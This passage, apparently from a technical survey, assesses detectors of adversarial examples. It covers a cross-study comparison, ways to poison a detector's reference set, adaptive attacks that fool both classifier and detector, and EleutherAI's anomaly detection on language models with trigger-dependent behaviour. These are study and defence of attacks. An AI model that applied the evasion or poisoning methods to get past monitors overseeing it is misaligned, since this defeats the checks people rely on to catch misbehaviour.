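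Although the Carlini-Wagner attack made the smallest perturbations, they were among the easiest to detect. On CIFAR-10, LID began to separate these images from clean ones only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and most clearly at the softmax layer, where the "features" are just the ten class probabilities. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops when two classes are almost tied, which is unusual for an image that the network classifies correctly, so LID may partly be measuring this near-tie. That can't be the whole explanation, because the basic iterative attack that stops when the label changes also ends near the decision boundary, and LID detects it much less well.

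The noisy images may partly explain the weak result for the fast gradient attack. Its perturbations are more than seven times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the noise in its comparison images is larger by the same factor. Images with that much noise may also have unusual features, which would make the adversarial images harder to tell apart from them.

Discarding misclassified images probably made the task easier. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 84.56%, so about 1,540 of the 10,000 test images were discarded. Many of them presumably lay close to a decision boundary or among images of another class, as adversarial images do. If a detector flagged 1% of correctly classified images and half of the misclassified ones, its false positive rate would be 1% in a test without the misclassified images and 8.6% in a test with them. An operator may not mind extra alarms on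 images the network got wrong, but these alarms still make real attacks harder to find.

Ma and colleagues don't report detection rates at a low false positive rate. If the scores of adversarial and other images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.989 would catch about 82% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.824 would catch only about 16%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the example shows that a difference of 0.165 in AUROC can mean a large difference in detection rate.

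### Eight detectors under the same attacks

Researchers who introduce a detector usually test it on their own networks with their own attack settings, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight published detectors on the same networks and attacks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier but didn't know there was a detector.

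Three of the eight detectors learn from adversarial examples. One combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty, and another is the LID detector. The third uses natural scene statistics, which describe how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies in ordinary photographs.

The other five use clean data only:

- Feature squeezing reduces an image's colour depth or smooths it, and flags the image if the network's output changes too much.
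- MagNet flags images that a separate network, trained to copy clean images, reproduces badly.
- Deep neural rejection trains support vector machines on the features of late layers and rejects an input if their highest class score is low.
- SFAD (selective and feature-based adversarial detection) looks for low confidence in additional classifiers, or for disagreement between them and the original one.
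- NIC (neural-network invariant checking) fits one-class support vector machines to the clean features of every layer and to the outputs of successive layers.

The table gives their results for 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, some of which are the same attack with different settings.

| Detector | Trained on attacks | Clean images flagged | Attacks caught, average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
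| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | Yes | 3.9% | 46.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Yes | 10.0% | 67.1% | 0% | 99.2% |
| Natural scene statistics | Yes | 6.6% | 47.9% | 5.3% | 99.9% |
| Feature squeezing | No | 5.1% | 43.9% | 0.2% | 78.2% |
| MagNet | No | 0.8% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Deep neural rejection | No | 10.0% | 27.2% | 4.3% | 53.3% |
| SFAD | No | 10.9% | 51.7% | 11.0% | 95.0% |
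| NIC | No | 10.1% | 78.7% | 43.6% | 100% |

The averages don't give a fair ranking, because the detectors flagged different shares of clean images. MagNet, for example, raised far fewer false alarms than NIC. MagNet's figures also leave out the second half of the original defence, which tries to repair images before the network classifies them. The averages depend on the choice of attacks, and 8 of the 18 were versions of projected gradient descent.

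The LID detector worked much better against larger perturbations. As the limit on fast gradient changes rose from 8 to 16 to 32 brightness steps (out of 255), the detection rate rose from 53% to 81% to 94%. Against the smallest projected gradient attack, the logistic regression learned no useful distinction and flagged no images, clean or adversarial. Against a somewhat larger one, it caught 48% of the attacks but also flagged 25% of the clean images. These results are much weaker than the AUROC of 0.989 from 2018 might suggest, though the two studies used different networks and different versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

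Feature squeezing had almost the opposite pattern. It caught 76% of the images from the smallest projected gradient attack but only 0.2% of those from a strong one that could change each colour value by up to 16 steps. It flagged 5.1% of clean images, so it was less likely to flag a strongly attacked image than a clean one. This is probably because a strong attack gives the wrong class such a large lead that a little smoothing doesn't change the network's output. LID caught 99.2% of the strongly attacked images. Combining the two detectors could therefore catch more attacks, although it would also produce more false alarms.

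NIC was the most successful detector overall. It is also the closest to the methods in the earlier sections, since it compares a network's features with those of clean images. It caught an average of 99.8% of the attacks on MNIST, 85.7% on SVHN and 100% on Tiny ImageNet, while flagging about 10% of clean images on each dataset.

On Tiny ImageNet, NIC caught every adversarial image from all 21 attacks for which Aldahdooh and colleagues report its results, including attacks that several other detectors missed completely. This result needs some caution, because such uniformity could mean that the detector responded to some other difference between the clean and attacked images, such as how the software prepared them. The published figures don't show whether it did. Detectors that do well on handwritten digits can also do much worse on varied photographs. Feature squeezing caught 94.6% of the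 attacks with full access to the classifier on MNIST but 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, and SFAD caught 90.0% and 35.5%.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also created adversarial images on a stand-in network and then used them against the original network. For CIFAR-10, the two networks had almost the same architecture. Detectors that learn from attacks did worse on these images. With one version of projected gradient descent, LID's detection rate fell from 94.4% to 2.8%, only slightly above its false positive rate of 1.8%. Its average on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.1% to 30.4%, and the average for kernel density with dropout uncertainty fell from 46.3% to 26.0%. Feature squeezing and deep neural rejection had about the same averages as before, and SFAD's average rose from 51.7% to 65.5%.

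The LID and kernel density detectors had apparently learned traces that an attack leaves in the specific network it targets. The detector based on natural scene statistics was also trained on attacks, but it uses pixels instead of the network's features, and its average barely changed. So training without attack examples, which is usually a handicap for unsupervised detectors, can keep them from depending on one way of making the attack.

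Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't include LOF, Mahalanobis distance or plain distance to the k-th neighbour, so their comparison can't rank these scores. NIC's results suggest that features of clean images can contain a useful signal, but LOF might not pick up the same signal, because it compares local densities while NIC draws a boundary around the clean data at each layer.

### Mahalanobis distance and robust classifiers

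Before a fuller study of its detectors in 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran an exploratory test of Mahalanobis distance as a detector of adversarial images. The group fitted the detector to the features of clean images. The detector's AUROC was about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but it did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist attacks.

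Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches about 13% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It would miss most attacks, even from an attacker who ignores it, unless the operator accepted many false alarms.

One likely reason the detector fails on the robust classifier is that the classifier was trained to be less sensitive to small changes in pixels, so an attack moves an image's features less. The attack can still change the label of an image near a decision boundary, and the small shift this requires may be well within the normal variation of clean data. If this is right, the detector works on a standard classifier because the perturbation moves that classifier's features too far, and making the classifier more robust removes the signal.

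A detector may add little protection behind a robust classifier, because the attacks that get past the classifier may also be the ones that leave little trace in its features. However, EleutherAI compared only one standard and one robust classifier, and other detectors might use different traces.

EleutherAI also tried features from attribution patching, a method that estimates how much a network's output would change if part of its internal activity were replaced with a more typical value. On the robust classifier, a Mahalanobis detector that used these estimates was slightly better than chance at most layers. EleutherAI did not test its detectors against attacks designed to evade them.

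### Local outlier factor on engine sensors

*DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) tested LOF on four datasets from a NASA simulation of aircraft engines. A neural network reads measurements such as temperature and pressure and predicts how much longer an engine will run before it fails. An attacker who slightly alters the measurements could make a worn engine seem healthy. The altered measurements are adversarial examples in a wider sense than usual, because the network predicts a number instead of a class.

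Gungor and colleagues calculated 37 features from short stretches of sensor data instead of taking features from the network under attack. These were 8 simple statistics such as the mean and range, 4 measures of how irregular the signal was, and 25 features from a separate network trained to remove noise. They then fitted LOF, with 20 neighbours, and a one-class support vector machine to the features of clean data. For the test, they replaced 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the inputs with adversarial versions made by the fast gradient sign method.

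They measured success with the $F_2$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) with recall $R$ (another name for the true positive rate):

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R} = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. Each missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm. LOF averaged 89% over all datasets and attack shares, while the one-class support vector machine reached at most 63%. LOF reached 100% on the simplest dataset but only 80% on the most complex one, which has more operating conditions and kinds of fault.

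On one dataset, LOF's $F_2$ score rose from 78% when 1% of the inputs were adversarial to 98% when 20% were. This score can rise even if the detector's error rates stay the same, because precision increases when attacks are more common. Gungor and colleagues attribute the increase to very rare attacks being harder to recognize. But LOF compares each input with a fixed set of clean data, so the number of other attacks in the test doesn't affect the outlier score it gives that input.

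Take the detector from the earlier example of rare attacks, which catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs, and give it 10,000 inputs with different shares of attacks:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
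| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The $F_2$ score nearly doubles, although the true and false positive rates stay the same. Gungor and colleagues' figures fit the same explanation. A detector that caught 98.8% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of clean inputs would score 78% when 1% of inputs are attacks and 98% when 20% are. Those rates would be very good, so the calculation doesn't count against LOF, but the rise in the score is not evidence that LOF recognizes attacks better when there are more of them.

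Some of the rise could still come from better detection. The features cover a stretch of time, so when attacks are more common, a single stretch may contain several altered readings and look more unusual. Separating this effect from the arithmetic would require the true and false positive rates at each attack share.

A high share of attacks also makes weak detectors look better. If 20% of inputs are adversarial, a system that flags every input has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an $F_2$ score of 0.56. If only 1% are adversarial, the same system scores 0.05. The support vector machine's best figure of 63% is therefore less impressive if it comes from the tests with many attacks.

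The choice of threshold also makes LOF's scores somewhat optimistic for an unsupervised detector. Gungor and colleagues tried six settings, from 0.001 to 0.2, for the share of clean data that each detector would treat as abnormal, and reported the best $F_2$ score. A defender without labelled attacks can't choose a setting this way. The best setting may also depend on the share of attacks in the data, because a looser threshold reduces precision less when attacks are common.

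The detection test used only the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that ignores the detector. The study therefore supports only the claim that LOF with well-chosen features of sensor data can do clearly better than a one-class support vector machine against such an attack. The results don't show how LOF would do with the internal features of the network under attack, or against an attack that changes the readings as little as possible.

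### Unusual behaviour in language models

EleutherAI also tested LOF on the internal features of language models, but to detect unusual behaviour instead of perturbed inputs. It trained Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to follow a simple rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer when the prompt contained a name such as Bob. The detector learned only from prompts with Alice-like names and had to flag those with Bob-like names. Nobody had optimized these prompts to mislead the model or the detector.

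An earlier version of the test used only two names, Alice and Bob, and a different detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. A detector could pass that test just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice", so EleutherAI used 16 names of each kind, with no overlap between the names in the clean data and those in the test. It also fitted the detectors to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The new names lowered the earlier detector's performance, in some tasks considerably.

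With the model's activations as features, LOF had an average AUROC of 0.846 and Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.871. These averages are misleading, because the results for individual tasks were mostly either very good or very poor. The table gives the results for six of the tasks, with the scores from all layers combined:

| Task | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
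| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Whether a city's population exceeds a given number | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.846 | 0.988 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.568 |

LOF never beat Mahalanobis distance in these six tasks, perhaps because the clean data didn't contain groups with very different densities, where LOF's ability to adapt to local density would help. LOF's AUROC on the sentence task rose from 0.513 to between 0.92 and 0.94 when EleutherAI used features from attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model contributed to the answer. Its average AUROC over all tasks stayed at about 0.85, so the new features helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

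Combining the layers mattered more than choosing between the two scores. The Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 0.635 on the population task when it used one layer at a time, but reached 1.000 when it combined the scores of all layers. For LOF, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.987. The layers apparently contain different parts of the evidence, and a designer who uses only one could easily choose a layer that misses it.

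Both detectors did slightly better on questions where the two ways of answering give the same result than on questions where the answers differ. LOF's average AUROC was 0.841 on the first kind and 0.807 on the second. This fits EleutherAI's aim of detecting a different internal process and not just a wrong answer. But a detector that had only learned to recognize the type of name would give the same pattern, which makes it harder to say what the detectors had found.

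The second detail is that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a fuller study of the same approach, left out modular addition for Mistral because the model had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. If this was also true in the earlier test, LOF's AUROC of 0.999 would have to come from the names or something else in the prompts, rather than from a difference in how the model answered. Tests with adversarial images have the same weakness, since a detector can score well by picking up any difference between the two sets of images.

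### Weaker results on a second model

EleutherAI had held out another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check its methods. EleutherAI later reported that the detectors worked about as well as before on arithmetic, but that all of them did poorly on the other tasks. Johnston and colleagues give averages below 0.8 for every detector on those tasks, with many close to 0.5.

Detection was poor partly because Llama hadn't always learned the unusual behaviour. In three of these tasks, it did not properly distinguish the two kinds of name, so there was little for a detector to find. But it did learn to distinguish them in the population task and in a task about whether a text is positive or negative, and detection was poor there too. On the population task, the same kind of detector had been almost perfect with Mistral.

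To find out why, EleutherAI measured how far apart the two groups of prompts were inside each model. At layer $i$, let $\mu_i^A$ and $\mu_i^B$ be the average activations for prompts with Alice-like and Bob-like names, and let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix of all the test prompts together. The separation is

$$S_i = \frac{\|\mu_i^A - \mu_i^B\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_i)},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_i)$ is the sum of the variances in all directions. If the averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 40, the separation is 0.1. If the total variance is 400, it is 0.01, and the same difference is much easier to lose among the ordinary variation between prompts.

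Separation predicted the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC very well and was lower in Llama than in Mistral. The three notable exceptions were layers of Mistral where detection worked well despite low separation. In these layers, the groups may have differed in a direction where clean prompts hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance gives such a direction a large weight, while $S_i$ weights all directions equally.

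A defender can't use this measure to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating $\mu_i^B$ requires examples of the unusual behaviour. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that doesn't require these examples, but it was only weakly related to the separation. A defender therefore has to test a detector again on each new model, even if it worked on the last one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe a related problem with image detectors in *GraphRectify*. When an operator replaces the classifier, its internal features change, and a detector built on the old features may no longer work. EleutherAI did fit new detectors for Llama, but most of the non-arithmetic results were still poor.

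More elaborate methods didn't help either. EleutherAI transformed the activations with a normalizing flow, a network that learns to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one without losing information. Mahalanobis distance then gave almost the same results as on the original activations. Features from a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations as combinations of a small number of learned patterns, gave no clear improvement.

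Johnston and colleagues also found that datasets easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. LOF and Mahalanobis distance were especially similar, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results. If this also holds for adversarial examples, the two would tend to miss the same attacks, so adding LOF to a Mahalanobis detector would catch few more. EleutherAI called its results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

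### Passing and failing a zero-knowledge test

Failing a zero-knowledge test is more informative than passing one. If a detector misses half of the attacks when nobody is trying to evade it, an attacker who does try should do at least as well. A detector that passes may still fail against such an attacker. For example, kernel density had an AUROC of 0.914 against Carlini-Wagner images in Ma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner had already defeated it on that dataset with an attack designed to evade it. For the same reason, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used attacks on both the classifier and the detector in their final evaluation.

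An attacker may do better than the average results suggest, even without a new attack. Someone who can try the 18 standard attacks on CIFAR-10 and see which images the system rejects can keep using the attack that gets through most often, without knowing how the detector works. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests, this would lower NIC's detection rate from 78.7% to 43.6%, and each of the other seven detectors would catch 11% or less.

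## Tests that change the clean data

The tests so far varied the attack and left the clean data alone. But designers build an unsupervised detector entirely from clean data, so it can also fail because of a problem with that data or with how they used it. Four claims have to be true, and each can be false:

- The reference set contains no attacks.
- The reference set resembles the clean inputs that the detector will meet in use.
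- The reference set is large enough for the dimension of the features and for the chosen number of neighbours, $k$.
- Nobody used attack examples to choose the features, the settings or the threshold.

A detector can satisfy all four and still depend on a quirk of one dataset.

### The blank borders of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner found such a quirk when they examined Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which uses principal component analysis. This analysis replaces the pixel axes with new ones, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had observed that adversarial images have unusually large values on the last components, where clean images barely vary.

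Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on MNIST by comparing the average size of each component in clean and adversarial images. The first components did not differ, but the later ones differed greatly, and the detector caught attacks that were not designed to evade it. This happened because MNIST's creators centred smaller pictures of digits on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mainly of these edge pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack makes the edge pixels slightly positive, which is enough for the detector to catch it. On CIFAR-10, the same analysis found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

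Mahalanobis distance on raw pixels would have the same weakness, because it divides each pixel's deviation by how much that pixel normally varies. If an edge pixel has a standard deviation of 0.001 and is uncorrelated with the others, changing it by 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance. A high detection rate on MNIST may therefore come from the images' blank borders rather than from a general property of adversarial examples. Designers can check this by setting the border of every image to zero before scoring, or by repeating the test on photographs.

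### Attacks inside the reference set

Ma and colleagues state that they assume, as earlier researchers did, that their initial dataset contains no adversarial examples. The assumption is reasonable for a standard research dataset, but less so for images that a company collects from its users.

A planted group with more than $k$ members can supply all $k$ nearest neighbours of a new attack. The members can also be each other's nearest neighbours, so the group looks like a dense cluster of clean data, and a new attack inside it has an LOF score of about 1.

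Three extra points are enough to show this in the example on the line, where the query at 0.6 scored 2.33 with $k = 2$. Suppose an attacker plants points at 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66. The query's nearest neighbours are now 0.58 and 0.62, each 0.02 away. Their k-distances are 0.08 and 0.04, so these replace the actual distances:

$$\mathrm{lrd}(0.6) = \frac{1}{(0.08 + 0.04)/2} = 16.67, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(0.6) = \frac{(16.67 + 12.5)/2}{16.67} = 0.88.$$

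The table shows what happens as the attacker adds the points one at a time. The last column shows the result if the designer takes the precaution of scoring every reference point against the others and removing the outliers.

| Planted points | Score of the query at 0.6 | Highest score of a planted point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | – |
| 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.47 |
| 0.58 and 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.33 |

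The precaution works against a single planted point, which scores 2.47. With three planted points, the highest score is only 1.33, the same as the query at 9, which was not very unusual.

A larger $k$ forces the attacker to plant more images, but with $k = 20$, about 20 similar images could be enough, which is 0.04% of a reference set of 50,000. The attacker must place them closer to the future attack than any clean images are, in features that the attacker may not know. Mahalanobis distance is much less sensitive to a few planted images. If 20 images all lay 10 units from the mean of a class with 5,000 images, they would shift that mean by only 0.04 units.

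### How much poison an attacker needs

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a system learns from. Detectors that keep updating themselves are particularly at risk. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates ways to poison a detector that uses principal components to find unusual network traffic, and develops a defence.

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how much poisoned data a simpler detector can withstand. The detector stores the last $n$ inputs and accepts a new one if it lies within a radius $r$ of their mean. Each accepted input replaces an old one in the stored data. The attacker's best strategy is to place each poisoned input at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want to hide. Each poisoned input moves the mean closer to that attack, until the detector accepts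 it.

Suppose the attacker supplies all the new inputs. If the detector discards old data as new inputs arrive, $i$ poisoned inputs move the mean by $i/n$ radii, where $n$ is the number of inputs at the start. If the detector keeps all its old data, they move the mean by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the mean by three radii takes 3,000 poisoned inputs in the first case and at least 19,000 in the second.

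An attacker who supplies only a share $\nu$ of the new inputs faces a stricter limit, because the clean inputs keep pulling the mean back. On average, the mean can never move further than

$$\frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}$$

radii, however long the attack continues. If 10% of the inputs are poisoned, the limit is 0.11 radii.

Kloft and Laskov tested this with 2,950 normal requests to a web server and 20 kinds of known web server attack. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so by the formula an attacker would have to control between about 5% and 15% of the traffic. The formula gives 15.2% for the most distant attack, and in a simulation the poisoning succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

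These figures are reassuring for a busy website, but they don't apply to LOF. To fool a detector based on a mean, an attacker must outweigh a large share of the data, whereas LOF depends only on the points around one input. Bhargava's thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (2019), derives estimates of the minimum number of poisoned points needed to hide an attack from LOF, from a one-class support vector machine and from a clustering method, and checks them against the numbers needed on standard test datasets. Bhargava also developed a way to detect poisoning from the gradual change it causes in the data, but this defence made the detectors worse at their ordinary task.

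The size of the training set matters for more complex detectors too. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) poisons an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal signals and flags those it reproduces badly. The poisoned signals change step by step from a normal signal into the one the attacker wants to hide. On artificial signals, the number of steps grew almost in proportion to the size of the attack and depended strongly on the number of training examples.

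### Filtering out the poison

A designer could try to remove poisoned points first, using LOF or a similar score. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, with data on spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Their attack poisoned a linear classifier's training data rather than a detector's reference set, but the filtering problem is the same. They mixed two poisoned points with 40 genuine ones and scored them with LOF, an isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and the distance to the nearest genuine point. Every method except LOF gave the poisoned points the highest scores on all the datasets.

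They then kept each poisoned point within a distance of 1 of the nearest genuine point, after rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1. In most cases, the poisoned points no longer had the highest scores, and many scored much lower than before.

Staying close to genuine data also made the attack weaker, so a filter can be useful even if an attacker can get past it. In a test on artificial data, one unrestricted poisoned point among 50 genuine ones reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that removed points more than 1 unit from their nearest neighbour, accuracy fell only to 94.1%.

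How useful a filter is depends on how much damage the attacker can do with inconspicuous points. *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) describes attacks that evaded several kinds of filter, including ones based on nearest neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) reports a poor result for LOF as well. The attack altered 5% of the records used to estimate how well a new decision rule, such as a treatment plan, would work. LOF flagged few of the altered records and few of the genuine ones. A strict threshold could partly explain this, so LOF might still rank the altered records higher than the genuine ones.

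The same trade-off matters when an attacker poisons the reference set, but there the attacker has an advantage. Points planted to hide a future attack only have to lie near it, so if that attack is close to clean data, the planted points will be too. Points meant to damage a classifier, by contrast, are often unusual because they have to change its predictions.

### Clean inputs that look unfamiliar

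Clean data also change for harmless reasons. A company might replace its cameras, or users might start uploading pictures of new products. A detector that flags anything unlike its reference set will also flag some of these inputs.

In the CIFAR-100 test of Szyc and colleagues, LOF flagged 63.9% of the unfamiliar images. Their study aimed to find such images, so these were correct detections, but in a detector of attacks they would be false alarms. If one clean input in ten came from these unfamiliar classes, the overall false positive rate would rise from 5% to 10.9%.

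Rejecting those images may still be the right decision, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for most of them. False alarms are harder to justify when the classes stay the same and only the recording conditions change. Suppose new equipment shifts every value in the example on the line by 0.3. A clean point that moves from 0.3 to 0.6 scores 2.33, while one that moves from 8 to 8.3 scores only 1.10. LOF's sensitivity to small displacements near dense groups helps it find attacks, but it also means that a harmless shift causes most of its false alarms in the most compact classes.

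A modest shift in the scores can cause many false alarms. If the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by one standard deviation increases the false positive rate to 9.2%. Testing on the original held-out images would not reveal this. Frederickson and colleagues point out the same problem with their distance filter. Lowering its threshold catches more poisoned data but also flags ordinary changes in the data as outliers.

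Adding recent inputs to the reference set keeps it up to date, but it also lets attackers poison the set with inputs of their own. Detectors that keep all their old data adapt poorly to change, so Kloft and Laskov analysed detectors that discard it. They found that discarding old data makes poisoning much easier. To keep the reference set both current and protected from poisoning, a designer needs an independent way to check new images, such as having people inspect them. Even inspection may not be enough, because people often can't see adversarial perturbations.

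### Reference sets that are too small

In the earlier example, LOF no longer detected the query at 0.6 when $k$ was raised from 2 to 4, because the tight group had only four points. Any class with $k$ or fewer reference images can cause this problem, so a rare class may need more images even if the whole reference set is large.

The number of images needed also depends on the dimension. If the clean data fill $m$ dimensions evenly, the number of reference points within a distance $r$ of an input is proportional to $N r^m$, so the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is proportional to

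$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m}.$$

With $m = 5$ and $k$ fixed, ten times as many images bring the $k$-th neighbour 37% closer. With $m = 20$, roughly the estimate given earlier for a class of CIFAR-10 images, they bring it only 11% closer, and halving the distance in that case would take about a million times as many images. More data is therefore unlikely to reveal a perturbation much smaller than the distance between neighbouring images. A designer has a better chance with lower-dimensional features, or with features that the attack shifts more.

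Ma and colleagues had better results with reference batches of 1,000 images than with 100, but closer neighbours may not be why the LID score improved. They varied $k$ from 10% to 90% of the batch, so at any given percentage, the neighbours lay at about the same distances in both batch sizes. The larger batch had ten times as many neighbours, which makes the estimate less noisy. In ideal conditions, its random error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so it falls from 22% with 20 neighbours to 7% with 200. Testing whether closer neighbours also help would require enlarging the batch while keeping $k$ fixed.

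Ma and colleagues argue that the logistic regression step in their detector more than compensates for the noise in small batches. That step is trained on attacks, so a detector built only from clean data can't use it.

### Attack examples hidden in the design

The published LID and Mahalanobis detectors both use such a regression to combine the scores from different layers, so their detection rates don't show how well a combination chosen without attacks would work.

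Attack examples can also be used to choose a detector's settings. When Ma and colleagues compared kernel density with LID, they chose the bandwidth that gave the highest AUROC, averaged over all the attacks. The best value was 3.79 on MNIST, 1.0 on SVHN and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, and kernel density's performance depended more on the bandwidth than LID's did on $k$. A defender without attack examples could choose the bandwidth that makes the clean data most likely, as Feinman and colleagues suggest, but that bandwidth may not be the best for catching attacks.

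An attack can also influence a detector through the choice of features, which is easier to overlook. A designer might draw 500 features at random from a network, make fast gradient versions of some clean images, and keep the ten features that change most relative to their normal variation. The attack has then determined which features the detector uses, even though the detector looks unsupervised because fitting a density score to them requires only clean images. Another attack might change different features. Choosing the features at random, or by their variance on clean images, would avoid this problem.

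The test procedure can give a detector information that it wouldn't have in use. Ma and colleagues' algorithm makes each adversarial image from an image in a clean batch and then compares it with the same batch, so the reference images include its unaltered original. In the early layers, this original may be far closer than any other image, and one very close neighbour can sharply lower the LID estimate. A clean image has no such near-copy in the batch, since the algorithm leaves out the image itself. Noisy images do have one, so its presence alone can't separate them from adversarial images, but it could help the regression recognize altered images. A real detector's reference set will rarely contain an attacker's original photograph, so a fairer test would compare each adversarial image with a batch that doesn't contain its original.

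## Tests with attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows the detector needs one image that does two things: the classifier must give it the wrong label, and the detector must accept it. Carlini and Wagner turned this into a single search by adding a term for the detector to their usual attack:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier term from the original attack. The new term $\ell_D$ is high while the detector would flag the image and falls to zero once the image looks normal enough to it. Gradient descent changes the pixels until both terms are low. Five of the ten detectors they attacked made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

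A successful attack proves that the detector can be evaded, and anyone can confirm this by running the image through the classifier and the detector. If an attack fails, either no image within the permitted distance fools both, or the search missed it.

### How a poor objective can flatter a detector

Removing the limit on the perturbation helps tell these two cases apart. With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with a clean photograph of an airplane, which the classifier would classify as an airplane and the detector would accept. Because a solution exists, an unlimited attack that fails must have a fault in its search.

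Carlini and Wagner ran into such a fault when they attacked dropout uncertainty, the score that Feinman and colleagues had added to kernel density. They first treated the detector's verdict as an extra class. If $D(x)$ is positive for flagged inputs, the logit of the extra class is

$$(1 + D(x)) \cdot \max_i Z(x)_i.$$

When the largest ordinary logit is 10, a detector output of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the enlarged classifier chooses that class. An output of −0.3 gives it a logit of 7, so the classifier chooses an ordinary class. An ordinary attack can then look for an image that the enlarged classifier assigns to the target class. This method worked against the supervised detector attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, and the mean $L_2$ size of the perturbation rose only from 0.169 to 0.227. The method failed against the dropout uncertainty detector, which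 still caught 60% of the images.

The uncertainty score depends on the network's probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during a search, while logits usually change by about one, so no single value of $c$ keeps the terms balanced. Carlini and Wagner therefore left the score out of the objective. They made several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and searched for an image that every copy assigned to the target class, because the uncertainty is low when all the copies agree.

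This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean $L_2$ size of the perturbations rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken. But if they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have concluded that it catches most informed attacks.

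Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine methods from one machine learning conference and found that seven had gradients that misled the search. Their attacks got past six of the seven completely and past the other one partly. They describe three causes:

- An operation such as rounding has a gradient that is zero or undefined.
- Randomness in the defence makes the gradient differ from one run to the next.
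- A very long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode.

An attacker can often work around rounding and randomness. For rounding, the attack runs the real operation but substitutes a smooth one when it calculates the gradient. For example, rounding 0.66 to 0.7 changes the value only a little, so the attack can calculate the gradient as if the value had stayed the same. For randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. An attack on a LOF detector with feature bagging would need this averaging if the detector drew new feature subsets for each input.

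### Kernel density

On CIFAR-10, kernel density didn't need an adaptive attack to fail. As noted earlier, 80% of the closest adversarial images already had a higher density than their originals. On MNIST the detector did catch ordinary Carlini-Wagner images, so Carlini and Wagner designed a detector term for it:

$$\ell_D(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

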